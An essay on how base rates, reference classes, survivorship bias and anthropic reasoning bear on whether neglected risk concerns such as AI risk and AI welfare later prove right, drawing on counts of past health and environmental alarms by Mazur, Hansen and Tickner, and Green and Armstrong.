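# What Base Rates Say About Marginal Risk Concerns Becoming Vindicated

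## The argument from past vindication

Some warnings that most experts once dismissed later proved right. People seeking money and attention for a new and unpopular worry often cite these cases, and a favourite example is the worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Around 2015, a small circle of researchers, philosophers and donors was concerned about it; now governments and AI companies employ people to work on it. Members of that circle have since raised other AI-related worries that most experts ignore, and some offer the earlier success as a reason to take these seriously too. The strength of that reason depends on the base rate, which is how often worries of this kind turn out to be right.

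*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) gives the clearest recent statement of the argument. Dylan Matthews posted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum on April 15, 2026. He used to write for Vox and now works for the grantmaker that was until recently called Open Philanthropy. In the summer of 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He knew them mainly for malaria nets and campaigns against cages for hens. On the main panel, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk discussed an AI takeover, and most of the people he met wanted to talk about that too.

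Matthews came away worried, and in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) he complained that computer science majors had persuaded one another that the way to save the world was to do computer science research. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He also attacked the arithmetic, in a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). Bostrom had estimated that the future could hold 10^54 human life-years if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate brains on computers, and had argued that even a 1% chance of this makes slight reductions in extinction risk enormously valuable in expectation. Matthews distrusted a method that lets a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweigh everything else.

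Eleven years on, he calls his dismissal an obvious mistake. He thinks he was wrong to rule out the possibility that AI would improve quickly, reshape economies and politics, and so be worth a career. He does not think he should have adopted the attendees' estimates of the danger, which differed widely then and still do. Some of the people he met in 2015 bet their careers on AI. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Askell now shapes the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

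Matthews draws two lessons. One is that a small group warning of a danger deserves more trust than he gave it, even when institutions are silent. In 2015 he assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing. He now thinks such institutions are poor at predicting the future or have little incentive to try. Most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning would scale, and COVID-19 caught businesses unprepared.

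The other lesson is to trust this particular community "much, much more". He supports it with some recent AI forecasts that were close to correct, and concedes that it is "a blunt heuristic". He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose similar speculation went badly wrong.

He asks readers only to hear such people out, and he himself still thinks that economic growth of 30% a year is not the most likely outcome. *Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, a forum post from 2026, goes further. It credits the movement with having been right about both AI and pandemics, and ends by telling anyone tempted to mock the movement's odder ideas to be careful, "because we might soon be vindicated". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses its own record more cautiously. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, it introduces its list of the problems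 that matter most today and mentions that it recommended work on preventing pandemics long before COVID-19.

### The premises

Put together and carried through to a decision about money, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Experts and institutions ignored or rejected some past concerns, including the concern about advanced AI, that turned out to be right.
2. Concerns of that kind are right often enough to deserve attention even while most experts reject them.
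3. Several AI-related concerns that most experts ignore today resemble the ones that turned out to be right.
4. If a concern is right, people who start work on it early can do far more good than people who wait until it is respectable.
5. So invest in today's marginal AI concerns.

Few people would deny that some rejected concerns proved right. The argument also depends on three other claims: that such concerns prove right often enough, that today's concerns resemble the earlier ones, and that early investment would help. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for the others.

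The 2015 conference is a single case, so it cannot show how often marginal risk concerns are vindicated. Even a long list of such cases would not give a rate, because it would leave out the concerns that were never vindicated.

Resemblance is easy to assert and harder to pin down. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, urges the movement to take up a range of neglected problems connected with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He writes that the situation reminds him of "AI takeover risk or biorisk circa 2014". The likeness he has in mind is practical: there is plenty of discussion, but few organisations or fellowships yet exist that could put newcomers to work. That bears on how much room there is for early effort. It has little bearing on whether the concerns are correct, since a field can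 be as small as AI safety was in 2014 and also be mistaken. (MacAskill's own case for these problems rests on their importance and neglect, and he does not lean on the movement's record.)

Starting early may not help even when the warning is sound. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj replies to Matthews that effective altruists who feared AI went on to speed it up. Some helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training step that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Others worked out early that larger models improve predictably, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway, but if he is even partly right, the people in the best-known success story were correct about the technology and still made the danger worse.

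The philosopher Evan Williams makes a closely related argument in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). He observes that nearly every past society committed grave wrongs while thinking well of itself. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice but kept slaves. Because people today are in much the same position, he infers that they probably have serious moral blind spots too. He also supposes that someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that current practice is not a moral catastrophe. The chance of being right on all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one practice is catastrophic.

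In the same calculation, each of the 15 possible catastrophes has only a 5% chance of being real, even though the chance that at least one is real is much higher. Williams therefore wants society to put far more into intellectual progress, so that it finds its mistakes sooner, and to keep enough wealth and flexibility in reserve to correct them, rather than back any single cause. His premises don't justify funding a particular AI concern without a further reason for choosing that one.

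### Marginal concerns, base rates and reference classes

A **marginal concern** is a claimed risk or moral problem that most relevant experts and institutions ignore or reject at a given time, whether or not the claim is true. AI takeover was a marginal concern in 2015 and is hardly one now.

A **base rate** is the share of cases in a defined group that had a given outcome. If a commuter's morning train was late on 10 of the last 100 working days, the base rate of lateness is 10%. Without other information, that is a sensible estimate of the chance that the train will be late tomorrow.

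A base rate is calculated from a **reference class**, the group of past cases to which someone compares a new one. The choice of class can change the rate a great deal. If tomorrow's forecast is for snow, and the train was late on 6 of the 12 snowy days among those 100 days, the commuter should probably estimate a 50% chance that it will be late. The rate for all 100 days is also correct, so the commuter has to decide which group of past days tomorrow most resembles.

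Choosing a reference class is much harder for marginal concerns, and the two lessons in Matthews's essay point to different classes. If the lesson is about silent institutions, the relevant past cases are all the concerns that small groups, including cranks, pressed while institutions paid no attention. If it is about one community, the relevant cases are that community's own past claims, which are far fewer and largely concern a single technology. Williams looks at whole societies and finds that almost all of them had moral blind spots. A sceptic may prefer the class of predictions of the end of the world, none of which has come true.

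### The concerns now in question

People apply the argument, or parts of it, to three AI-related concerns. MacAskill includes all three in his list of causes that deserve more people and money.

- **AI welfare** is the question whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and how to treat them if they do. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future.
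- **Gradual loss of human influence** is the worry that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reason that these systems serve human interests largely because they depend on human work, and that AI may end the dependence. The scenario has its critics, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms behind it.
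- **Very large-scale future suffering**, or s-risk, covers events that would cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", a definition that DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, takes from earlier work. Those who give it priority point out that the number of sentient beings in the future could be astronomical.

The appeal to history is most explicit in discussions of AI welfare. *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, an online essay on whether such work can wait, notes that people have always been slow to care about the welfare of others. It treats this as an "outside-view reason" to begin sooner, meaning a reason drawn from a reference class, though its author is unsure how much weight the point deserves.

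### Acceptance without vindication

People often confuse vindication with acceptance. A concern is **vindicated** when later evidence shows that it was substantially correct. It is **accepted** when experts, institutions or the public come to take it seriously, whether or not anyone has shown it to be correct.

Concern about AI welfare is taken much more seriously than it used to be, but it has not been shown to be correct. As the Center for Reducing Suffering (2026) recounts, Google fired engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he said publicly that one of its chatbots had become sentient. In April 2025 Anthropic opened a research programme on the welfare of its own models, and that August it announced that some of them would be able to end abusive conversations. Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, puts the chance that current models have some form of conscious experience at 20%.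 Critics remain, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who calls such efforts "premature" and "dangerous".

AI welfare has gone from the fringe to a company research programme in about three years, but nobody has established whether any AI system can suffer. Anthropic reports some odd behaviour, such as a model swinging back and forth between conflicting answers, but says it is highly uncertain what this means. Someone who counted AI welfare today as a marginal concern that "turned out to be right" would be counting a change in attitudes.

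The concern about advanced AI needs the same care because the 2015 worries had several parts. AI has improved fast and come to matter enormously, as predicted. It is still unsettled whether AI will escape human control or cause a catastrophe on the scale the conference speakers had in mind, and Matthews accordingly says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility. Counting "AI risk" as a single vindicated concern therefore combines a prediction that came true with one that remains open.

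Some supposed successes cannot count as vindication. *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* counts the movement's embrace of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top priority, among the things the movement got right. One commenter objected that longtermism is a value commitment, and that holding it is not evidence of good judgement about facts. No later event could show longtermism to be correct in the way that a pandemic confirms a warning about pandemics.

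### The case and the reply

Defenders of the argument can point out that institutions have reasons to stay quiet about marginal concerns. A bank gains little by preparing for a technology that does not exist yet, and an academic who writes about one risks ridicule. If these pressures suppress true and false concerns alike, silence is poor evidence against any of them. Defenders can make this case without claiming that most marginal concerns are right. They can add that the same community worried early about both AI and pandemics, which makes a single lucky guess a less plausible explanation of its record.

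Marginal concerns can also be cheap to fund. *Is AI welfare work puntable?* gives a rough guess that AI welfare receives 50 to 100 times less money than AI safety. At that level, a modest sum could shape the whole field. If the stakes are as large as proponents believe, a few correct concerns could justify the money spent on many mistaken ones, and a society that waited for consensus would start late on the most urgent problems.

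The sceptic can grant that the people at the 2015 conference were right about the pace of AI and still resist the conclusion. Freddie deBoer observes in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that the belief in an imminent rupture in history recurs across eras and social systems. Everyone who has predicted the end times has been wrong, and each thought himself the exception because he was cleverer than those before him. Less apocalyptic forecasters have also done badly. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu recalls reviewing the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022 and finding both the results and the reasoning generally wrong. That history includes many small, confident groups that institutions ignored. The AI group stands out because we now know how one of its predictions turned out, which nobody yet knows about the concerns that are marginal today.

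*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises the neuroscientist Anil Seth's warning that wrongly treating AI systems as conscious could divert scarce resources and hamper efforts to keep those systems under control. On this view, investing in AI welfare could set back work on AI safety, the concern whose vindication people cite as a reason to make that investment. The sceptic can also doubt that good judgement about AI safety carries over to AI welfare. Foreseeing how quickly AI would improve took an understanding of trends in computing, but whether a machine can suffer is a question in the philosophy of mind. No one has a track record on that question, because no forecast about it has ever been resolved.

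## Why a list of vindicated concerns gives no rate

A list of vindicated concerns gives no rate without the total number of comparable concerns people raised. Suppose someone names ten marginal concerns that later proved right, and all ten are genuine. If people raised 20 such concerns altogether, half of them came true. If they raised 200, the rate is 5%, and if they raised 2,000, it is 0.5%. The list would be the same in all three cases, so it can't by itself show how likely another concern is to prove right.

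Even a complete list would give only a range, because some concerns on it would be unresolved. Say that later evidence vindicated 10 of the 200, showed 150 to be false alarms and left 40 open. The final rate could be anything from 5% to 25%, depending on how the open cases turn out. Leaving them out gives about 6% (10 of 160). Counting a few of them as vindicated because experts now take them seriously gives a higher figure without any new evidence.

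### The coffee argument and its mirror image

Sceptics have lists of their own, often with a single entry. One such entry is coffee, which people used to fear, partly because monarchs thought coffee houses bred revolution. Coffee turned out to be fine, the argument goes, so AI will be too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared the two fears, and other versions of the argument use overpopulation or global cooling instead.

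The fact that one fear was groundless doesn't show that the next one is. Many dangers have turned out to be real, and people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had done great harm. The coffee argument therefore needs a general rule to support it, but the obvious candidates don't fit all its examples. Overpopulation and global cooling aren't technologies, so they don't support a rule that new technologies rarely go wrong. A rule that the world never ends wouldn't cover coffee, because its critics never thought it would kill everyone.

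People who worry about AI use the same kind of argument in the other direction. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". By the usual account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Stuart Russell tells the story as a warning to anyone who rules out superintelligent AI, and the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have used it in similar ways. Anyone who rejects the coffee argument has reason to doubt this one too, because experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

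The story of Rutherford and Szilard is also less tidy than it sounds. Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points to Ord's own footnotes, where Ord reports that Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to release nuclear energy, and that the exact timing is disputed. Similarly, Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", a few years before he oversaw the first one. Asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Events with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten, so this may not have been a bad forecast. A commenter replied that an expert who says "remote" and means ten per cent misleads the public just as badly. Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell repeatedly used the same few cases, and took this as weak evidence that clear-cut blunders by experts are hard to find.

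Both arguments look better if they claim less, but even then they don't give a rate. The Rutherford story could be used only to show that experts have been wrong about this sort of thing at least once. That refutes anyone who is completely certain, but few people are, and it doesn't show that another error is likely, just as somebody winning last week's lottery gives a ticket holder no reason to expect a prize. Either example could instead be used to remind the listener of other moral panics, or of other confident experts who were wrong. But the listener also knows of cases that went the other way, and to decide which memories to trust, they would have to count cases to find out which kind is more common.

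Anyone counting vindicated warnings has to decide what counts as vindication. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries organise, in England before 1688 and in France a century later. Machines put textile workers out of work, and books made educated people worse at reciting long poems from memory, much as Socrates had feared. Defenders of the mocked warnings therefore reply that the worriers often predicted the effects correctly. The worriers misjudged the overall balance, since books and looms brought benefits that few people would now give up. Many of these warnings were correct if the test is whether the predicted effect occurred, but nearly all were false alarms if the test is whether the change was a disaster. A fair count would judge each warning by what it claimed, so a king who expected plots in coffee houses would count as vindicated, but not one who expected society to collapse.

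These examples were also selected. The blogger titotal responded with predictions that failed, including the Y2K bug and the Rapture, which believers had expected the month before. titotal's main point was that swapping examples is a very poor way to find out whether any particular prediction is right. In titotal's view, sceptics are claiming that people tend to overestimate the threat from new things, and only an unbiased set of cases could refute that claim.

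Y2K is hard to classify as a vindicated or unvindicated concern. Many computers stored years as two digits and would have misread the year 2000. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived, but programmers had worked hard beforehand to fix the fault. By some accounts, countries that prepared much less also had no serious trouble, which would suggest that the warnings were exaggerated. However, those countries may have had fewer vulnerable computers, or have used software that others had already fixed.

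An unbiased set of cases is hard to find. In *marcel2's quick takes*, marcel2 asked several people in AI safety whether they knew of a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology, and found no such project. marcel2 also complains that the sceptics' lists of "tech panics" include bicycles and electricity but leave out nuclear weapons, which people had good reason to fear. Counts of past alarms do exist, but their results differ.

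### What a chosen example is worth

A deliberately chosen example should barely change anyone's mind, as Aird explains in a footnote. The Rutherford and Fermi cases show only that people who went looking for mistaken experts found four. There are so many old forecasts to search that they could have found four almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. It would be alarming if the first four forecasts drawn at random had all been badly wrong.

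*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* lists things that Yudkowsky got wrong and is unusually open about the list's limits. Its author was not sure the examples were representative and decided to call them "cherry-picked". Readers can therefore take the list as proof that the mistakes happened without drawing any conclusion about how often Yudkowsky was wrong.

Bayes' rule puts the point in numbers. In its odds form it reads:

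posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. When the evidence is a feature of a warning, the ratio is how many times as often that feature appears among true warnings as among false alarms. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

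Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the ten vindicated concerns came from a pool of 20 or a pool of 2,000. They draw one concern from the pool at random, and it is one of the ten. The chance of that was 50% with the small pool and 0.5% with the large one, so the likelihood ratio is 100, and even odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the small pool. If an advocate instead picks out a vindicated concern and presents it, the odds stay even, because the advocate could have done so with either pool and the likelihood ratio is 1.

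The same rule shows how much the missing denominator matters when assessing a new concern. If the concern has a feature found in 60% of vindicated concerns but only 20% of false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 3. If the past pool held 200 concerns, 10 of them vindicated, the prior odds were 1 to 19, and they become 3 to 19, or a chance of about 14%. Counting the concerns directly gives the same answer. Six of the 10 vindicated concerns and 38 of the 190 false alarms had the feature, so 6 of the 44 concerns with the feature were vindicated.

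| Comparable past concerns | Vindicated | Base rate | Chance for a new concern with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The feature is equally good evidence in every row. An advocate who knows only the ten successes can show that a new concern has the feature and still not know whether its chance of being vindicated is 75% or 1.5%.

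### The concerns nobody remembers

The denominator is hard to find because most failed warnings leave little behind. A pamphlet goes out of print, a worried engineer changes jobs, and historians have little reason to write about a harm that never came. Someone who reconstructs the past from what is still famous will therefore find too few failures. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to Abraham Wald's work on damaged aircraft in the Second World War, where the aircraft that came back showed only the damage that an aircraft could survive.

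Some successes are forgotten too. If an engineer warns that a part will crack, and the firm checks, agrees and changes the design, the warning soon becomes a line in a safety standard. Decades later nobody remembers the dispute. A list of famous vindications leaves out such cases and favours those in which institutions resisted for years and many people suffered. Forgotten successes make the success rate look too low, but forgotten failures make it look too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

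Timing introduces another error, even when nobody forgets a warning. Suppose that in 2020 people wrote down ten warnings, each about an event that might happen at any time before 2040, and that three of the events have happened by 2026. The other seven warnings can't be counted as failures until 2040, so every warning settled by 2026 is a success. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows that such data always overstate how often events happen, because they include events that happened early but leave out warnings that will expire without coming true. The forecasting site Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record. People who discuss vindicated concerns seldom do, and a concern with no deadline has no date on which it can be counted as a failure.

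### Predictions of extinction

Freddie deBoer is right that everyone who predicted the end times has been wrong. But anyone alive to check past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, because a correct one would have left nobody to record it. This can make the record seem uninformative.

Researchers have argued over the same idea in the study of natural disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the long survival of life on Earth gives a false sense of security, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have escaped destruction. Even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers would see no such disaster in their planet's past.

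Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and calculated its size in a simple model that builds on Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). If 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption over some long period, about 500 will have one. If intelligent life survives only one eruption in ten, 50 of those planets will still have observers at the end, as will the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, will then have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the event gets deadlier, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

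Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves out some of the evidence. Survivors on a dangerous planet do see fewer eruptions than they should expect, but dangerous planets rarely have survivors, so long survival is itself evidence that the danger is low.

Suppose a planet's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption. The planet may be dangerous, with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, or calm, with a 1 in 11 chance. Life is about 280 times more likely to last through all 11 periods on the calm planet. Among planets where life did last, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times more likely on a dangerous planet, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two likelihood ratios favour the calm planet by about 70 to 1. Someone who ignored survival and treated eruptions like coin tosses would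 get the same ratio.

Thomas thinks a misleading analogy makes the anthropic shadow seem plausible. A woman fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only big fish, so her catch is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. But if she knew that somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's volcanoes from a safe distance. The Martian would exist whatever happened on Earth, so it can treat a record with few large eruptions as evidence that they are rare. A human with the same record has no reason to conclude anything different.

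*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post by Toby Crisford, illustrates the objection with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If survival carried no information, the player would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. Yet players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000. A commenter who first defended the anthropic shadow later withdrew the defence. Crisford could produce the effect only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that people should compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their own planet's history.

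That second assumption is a choice of reference class, and there is no settled theory of how to make that choice. Under one rule, a person's own existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. Under a rival rule, people should reason as if they were a random draw from some group of observers, and the answer can depend on the group. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a framework in which the choice of group makes no real difference if the group is large enough. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, denies that observers need special treatment. Thomas concedes that his analysis depends on a disputed view about when people should match their confidence to known chances. Still, nobody has given a good reason to ignore the evidence of survival, and the roulette player would be foolish to do so.

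Correcting for survivorship seems to make little difference in practice. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started with the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has lasted. If the yearly risk from natural causes were above 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. They then allowed for the possibility that only a long-lived species could do the calculation. In most of their models the bound hardly moved, because any scientists in a species under heavy risk would probably have appeared early and would see a short past. The exception is a model in which scientists take a fixed and very long time to appear, which the paper describes as implausible.

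So the failed predictions of extinction do count against the next one. Suppose there have been 100 of them, each with the same independent chance of being right. If that chance were 10%, the probability of all 100 failing would be about 1 in 38,000. If it were 1%, the probability would be 37%, and if it were 0.1%, 90%. The record is good evidence against such predictions often being right, but it barely helps distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. A sceptic would need to distinguish the two when the claim is that everyone will die.

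The predictions also differed in kind. A failed prophecy of the Rapture is weak evidence about the risk from a comet and perhaps weaker evidence about the risk from AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bound guarantees nothing about dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear or biological warfare. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of about one planet-sterilising catastrophe per billion years also excludes disasters that only new technology makes possible.

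Survivors also cannot work out a likelihood ratio for any feature of extinction warnings. They would need to know how often the feature appears among true warnings, and they will never have any true ones to examine. They can use the record to put an upper limit on the base rate, but not to learn which features make an extinction warning more credible. Evidence about those features has to come from warnings of smaller disasters, which leave people alive to compare the true warnings with the false alarms.

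## Three counts of past alarms and why they disagree

Even when a warning about chemicals, medicines or pollution proves right, people survive to check it, so researchers can count how many such warnings were right. Three such counts give very different answers. Allan Mazur (2004), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, judged 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and found 18 valid, or 58%. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 warnings that critics had dismissed as overreactions. They scored about a third as real risks and another third as unresolved, and found only four cases in which a government had acted on a risk that did not exist. Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, compared the alarm about global warming with 26 earlier alarms and concluded that all 26 had been wrong.

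Small samples can't explain the gap between 58% and 0%. If Mazur's 31 warnings were a random sample, the true share of valid warnings would probably lie between 41% and 74% (the 95% interval). For the count that found no valid warnings among 26, the same calculation gives at most 13%. The difference must come largely from which warnings the researchers picked and how they scored them.

### Where the cases came from

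Mazur took his cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public controversies over technology. They include fluoridation, the insecticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills. According to Resources' review of *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur wanted cases a generation old because research since Lawless's book had changed the verdict on many of them. Mazur had little room to bias the total by choosing convenient examples, because Lawless had drawn up the list before many of the verdicts were firm.

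Hansen and Tickner started from critics' frequent complaint that the precautionary principle leads to needless regulation. The principle holds that governments should act on a serious threat before the science is certain. In 2001 the European Environment Agency had published a volume of case studies, all about early warnings that governments had ignored, with harmful results. While preparing it, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of the opposite mistake, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a later volume was meant to provide such examples. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

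Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called a needless regulation. Most came from a few books. They cite one of these, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, for 28 cases. It starts with the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries and goes on to cover DDT, cyclamates and saccharin.

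So someone had already called every warning on the list false. Warnings that nobody disputes any longer, such as the one about the drug thalidomide, could not be included. The figure of four in 88 therefore covers only disputed warnings. It is not a false-alarm rate for warnings in general, which would have to count the undisputed ones too.

The 88 cases are better evidence about the critics' reliability. If Hansen and Tickner scored them correctly, at least 28 of the 88 supposed false alarms (32%) concerned real risks. Of the 28 scares they took from the American Council on Science and Health, they scored six as real and accepted only two as regulatory false positives. They conclude more broadly that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", where a false negative is a real hazard that governments failed to act on. But they never counted false negatives, and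 every case in the 2001 volume was selected because it was one. Measuring how often precautionary rules turn out to be needless would require starting with a list of such rules.

Green and Armstrong, who both study forecasting methods, wanted cases that resembled the alarm over global warming. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript, describes how they searched the literature and asked experts for suggestions. They received 71 and kept 26 that met three conditions:

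- the alarm rested on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment;
- experts, politicians and the media endorsed it;
- it came with calls for strong action.

The 26 alarms run from Thomas Malthus's prediction of famine in 1798 to fears about mobile phone towers in 2008. *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, testimony to the US Congress by Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), lists them all. By their account, the three first reviewed the methods of climate forecasters and concluded that the alarm was "the product of an anti-scientific political movement". They then looked for analogies to predict how the movement would turn out.

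Green and Armstrong could still have counted accurately after making up their minds, and they took some steps against bias. They asked researchers who believed global warming was dangerous for suggestions, and invited outsiders to submit their own ratings. But they decided themselves which of the 71 suggestions were similar enough to keep, and then scored those. The wording of their request may also have affected which cases experts suggested. They asked for cases of "widespread alarm" over harm that people could avert only at considerable cost, and the word "alarm" may have led experts to think of scares before proven hazards such as asbestos.

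A list also depends on what its compiler treats as one case. Three of Green and Armstrong's 26 cases are predictions of famine from population growth, by Malthus, by Paul Ehrlich in 1968 and by Donella Meadows and her co-authors in 1972. Counting these as one alarm would leave 24 cases and two fewer failures. Similarly, second-hand smoke appears three times in Hansen and Tickner's list. They scored the lung cancer warning as a real risk and the hearing loss warning as unresolved. For breast cancer, they objected that the critic had defined the risk too narrowly.

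### What counted as a false alarm

Mazur sorted his warnings into two groups, those that rested on a real threat to health and those that did not. Hansen and Tickner used six categories, and their definition of a regulatory false positive is demanding. It has two parts:

1. Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and acted to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the risk they had suspected.

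They took "high confidence" from the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where it means 67% to 95%. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, then at journal articles. If expert panels disagreed and nobody could explain why, they did not count the case as a false positive.

Adding up the entries in their full list gives these totals:

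| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism shows how much the first part of the definition matters. It began with a 1998 study of 12 children. Large studies later found no link, and most of the original authors withdrew their support for the finding. Anyone counting warnings would call this a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as an unregulated alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so it is not among their four false alarms.

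Four cases remain. The US government required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not affect people in the same way. In 1976 President Ford tried to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu that never spread. The US Food and Drug Administration held back approval of irradiated food, which reviewers have since found safe for consumers. And in 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, the southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest for a second year. The blight came back but did less damage than the department expected.

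The second part of the definition makes it hard to prove any alarm false. Studies can show that a harm is small or undetectable, but seldom that it is absent. Hansen and Tickner point out that when they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A false warning could therefore stay in the unresolved group for decades.

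*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox 2007) praises the idea of counting false positives but argues that Hansen and colleagues' original study of the 88 cases classified risks as real too easily. According to Cox, the study called risks real merely because scientists knew of no safe threshold, or because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions. He also objected that it treated ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Cox argued that these criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

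In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner grant that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and that judging whether a regulation is excessive is highly subjective. They say they set out their categories so that others could repeat the work, and they stand by their main finding that many alleged false positives were not false positives. That finding could hold in a weaker form even if Cox's objection is right. If a third of the 28 real risks belonged among the unresolved cases, the critics would still have been wrong about 18 or 19 cases and premature about some 40 more.

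Green and Armstrong independently scored the accuracy of each forecast from −1 to +1. A score of +1 meant the forecast was accurate, 0 that the predicted effect was minor or absent, and −1 that the effect went in the opposite direction. No alarm received +1. They also judged that governments had acted on 23 of the alarms, and that this action had done harm in 20 cases and good in none.

Three of the warnings scored as inaccurate were substantially right: those about brain damage from leaded petrol, lung disease from asbestos, and second-hand smoke. The scoring rule therefore doesn't measure whether warnings come true.

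The statistician Andrew Gelman checked two of the scores in 2013. Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach and had no quarrel with the stated procedure. He then turned to the cases he knew about. Green and Armstrong had scored the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer at −1. Gelman's impression was that most experts think wiring has no effect on cancer, which should make it 0. (A score of −1 would mean that wiring protects people.)

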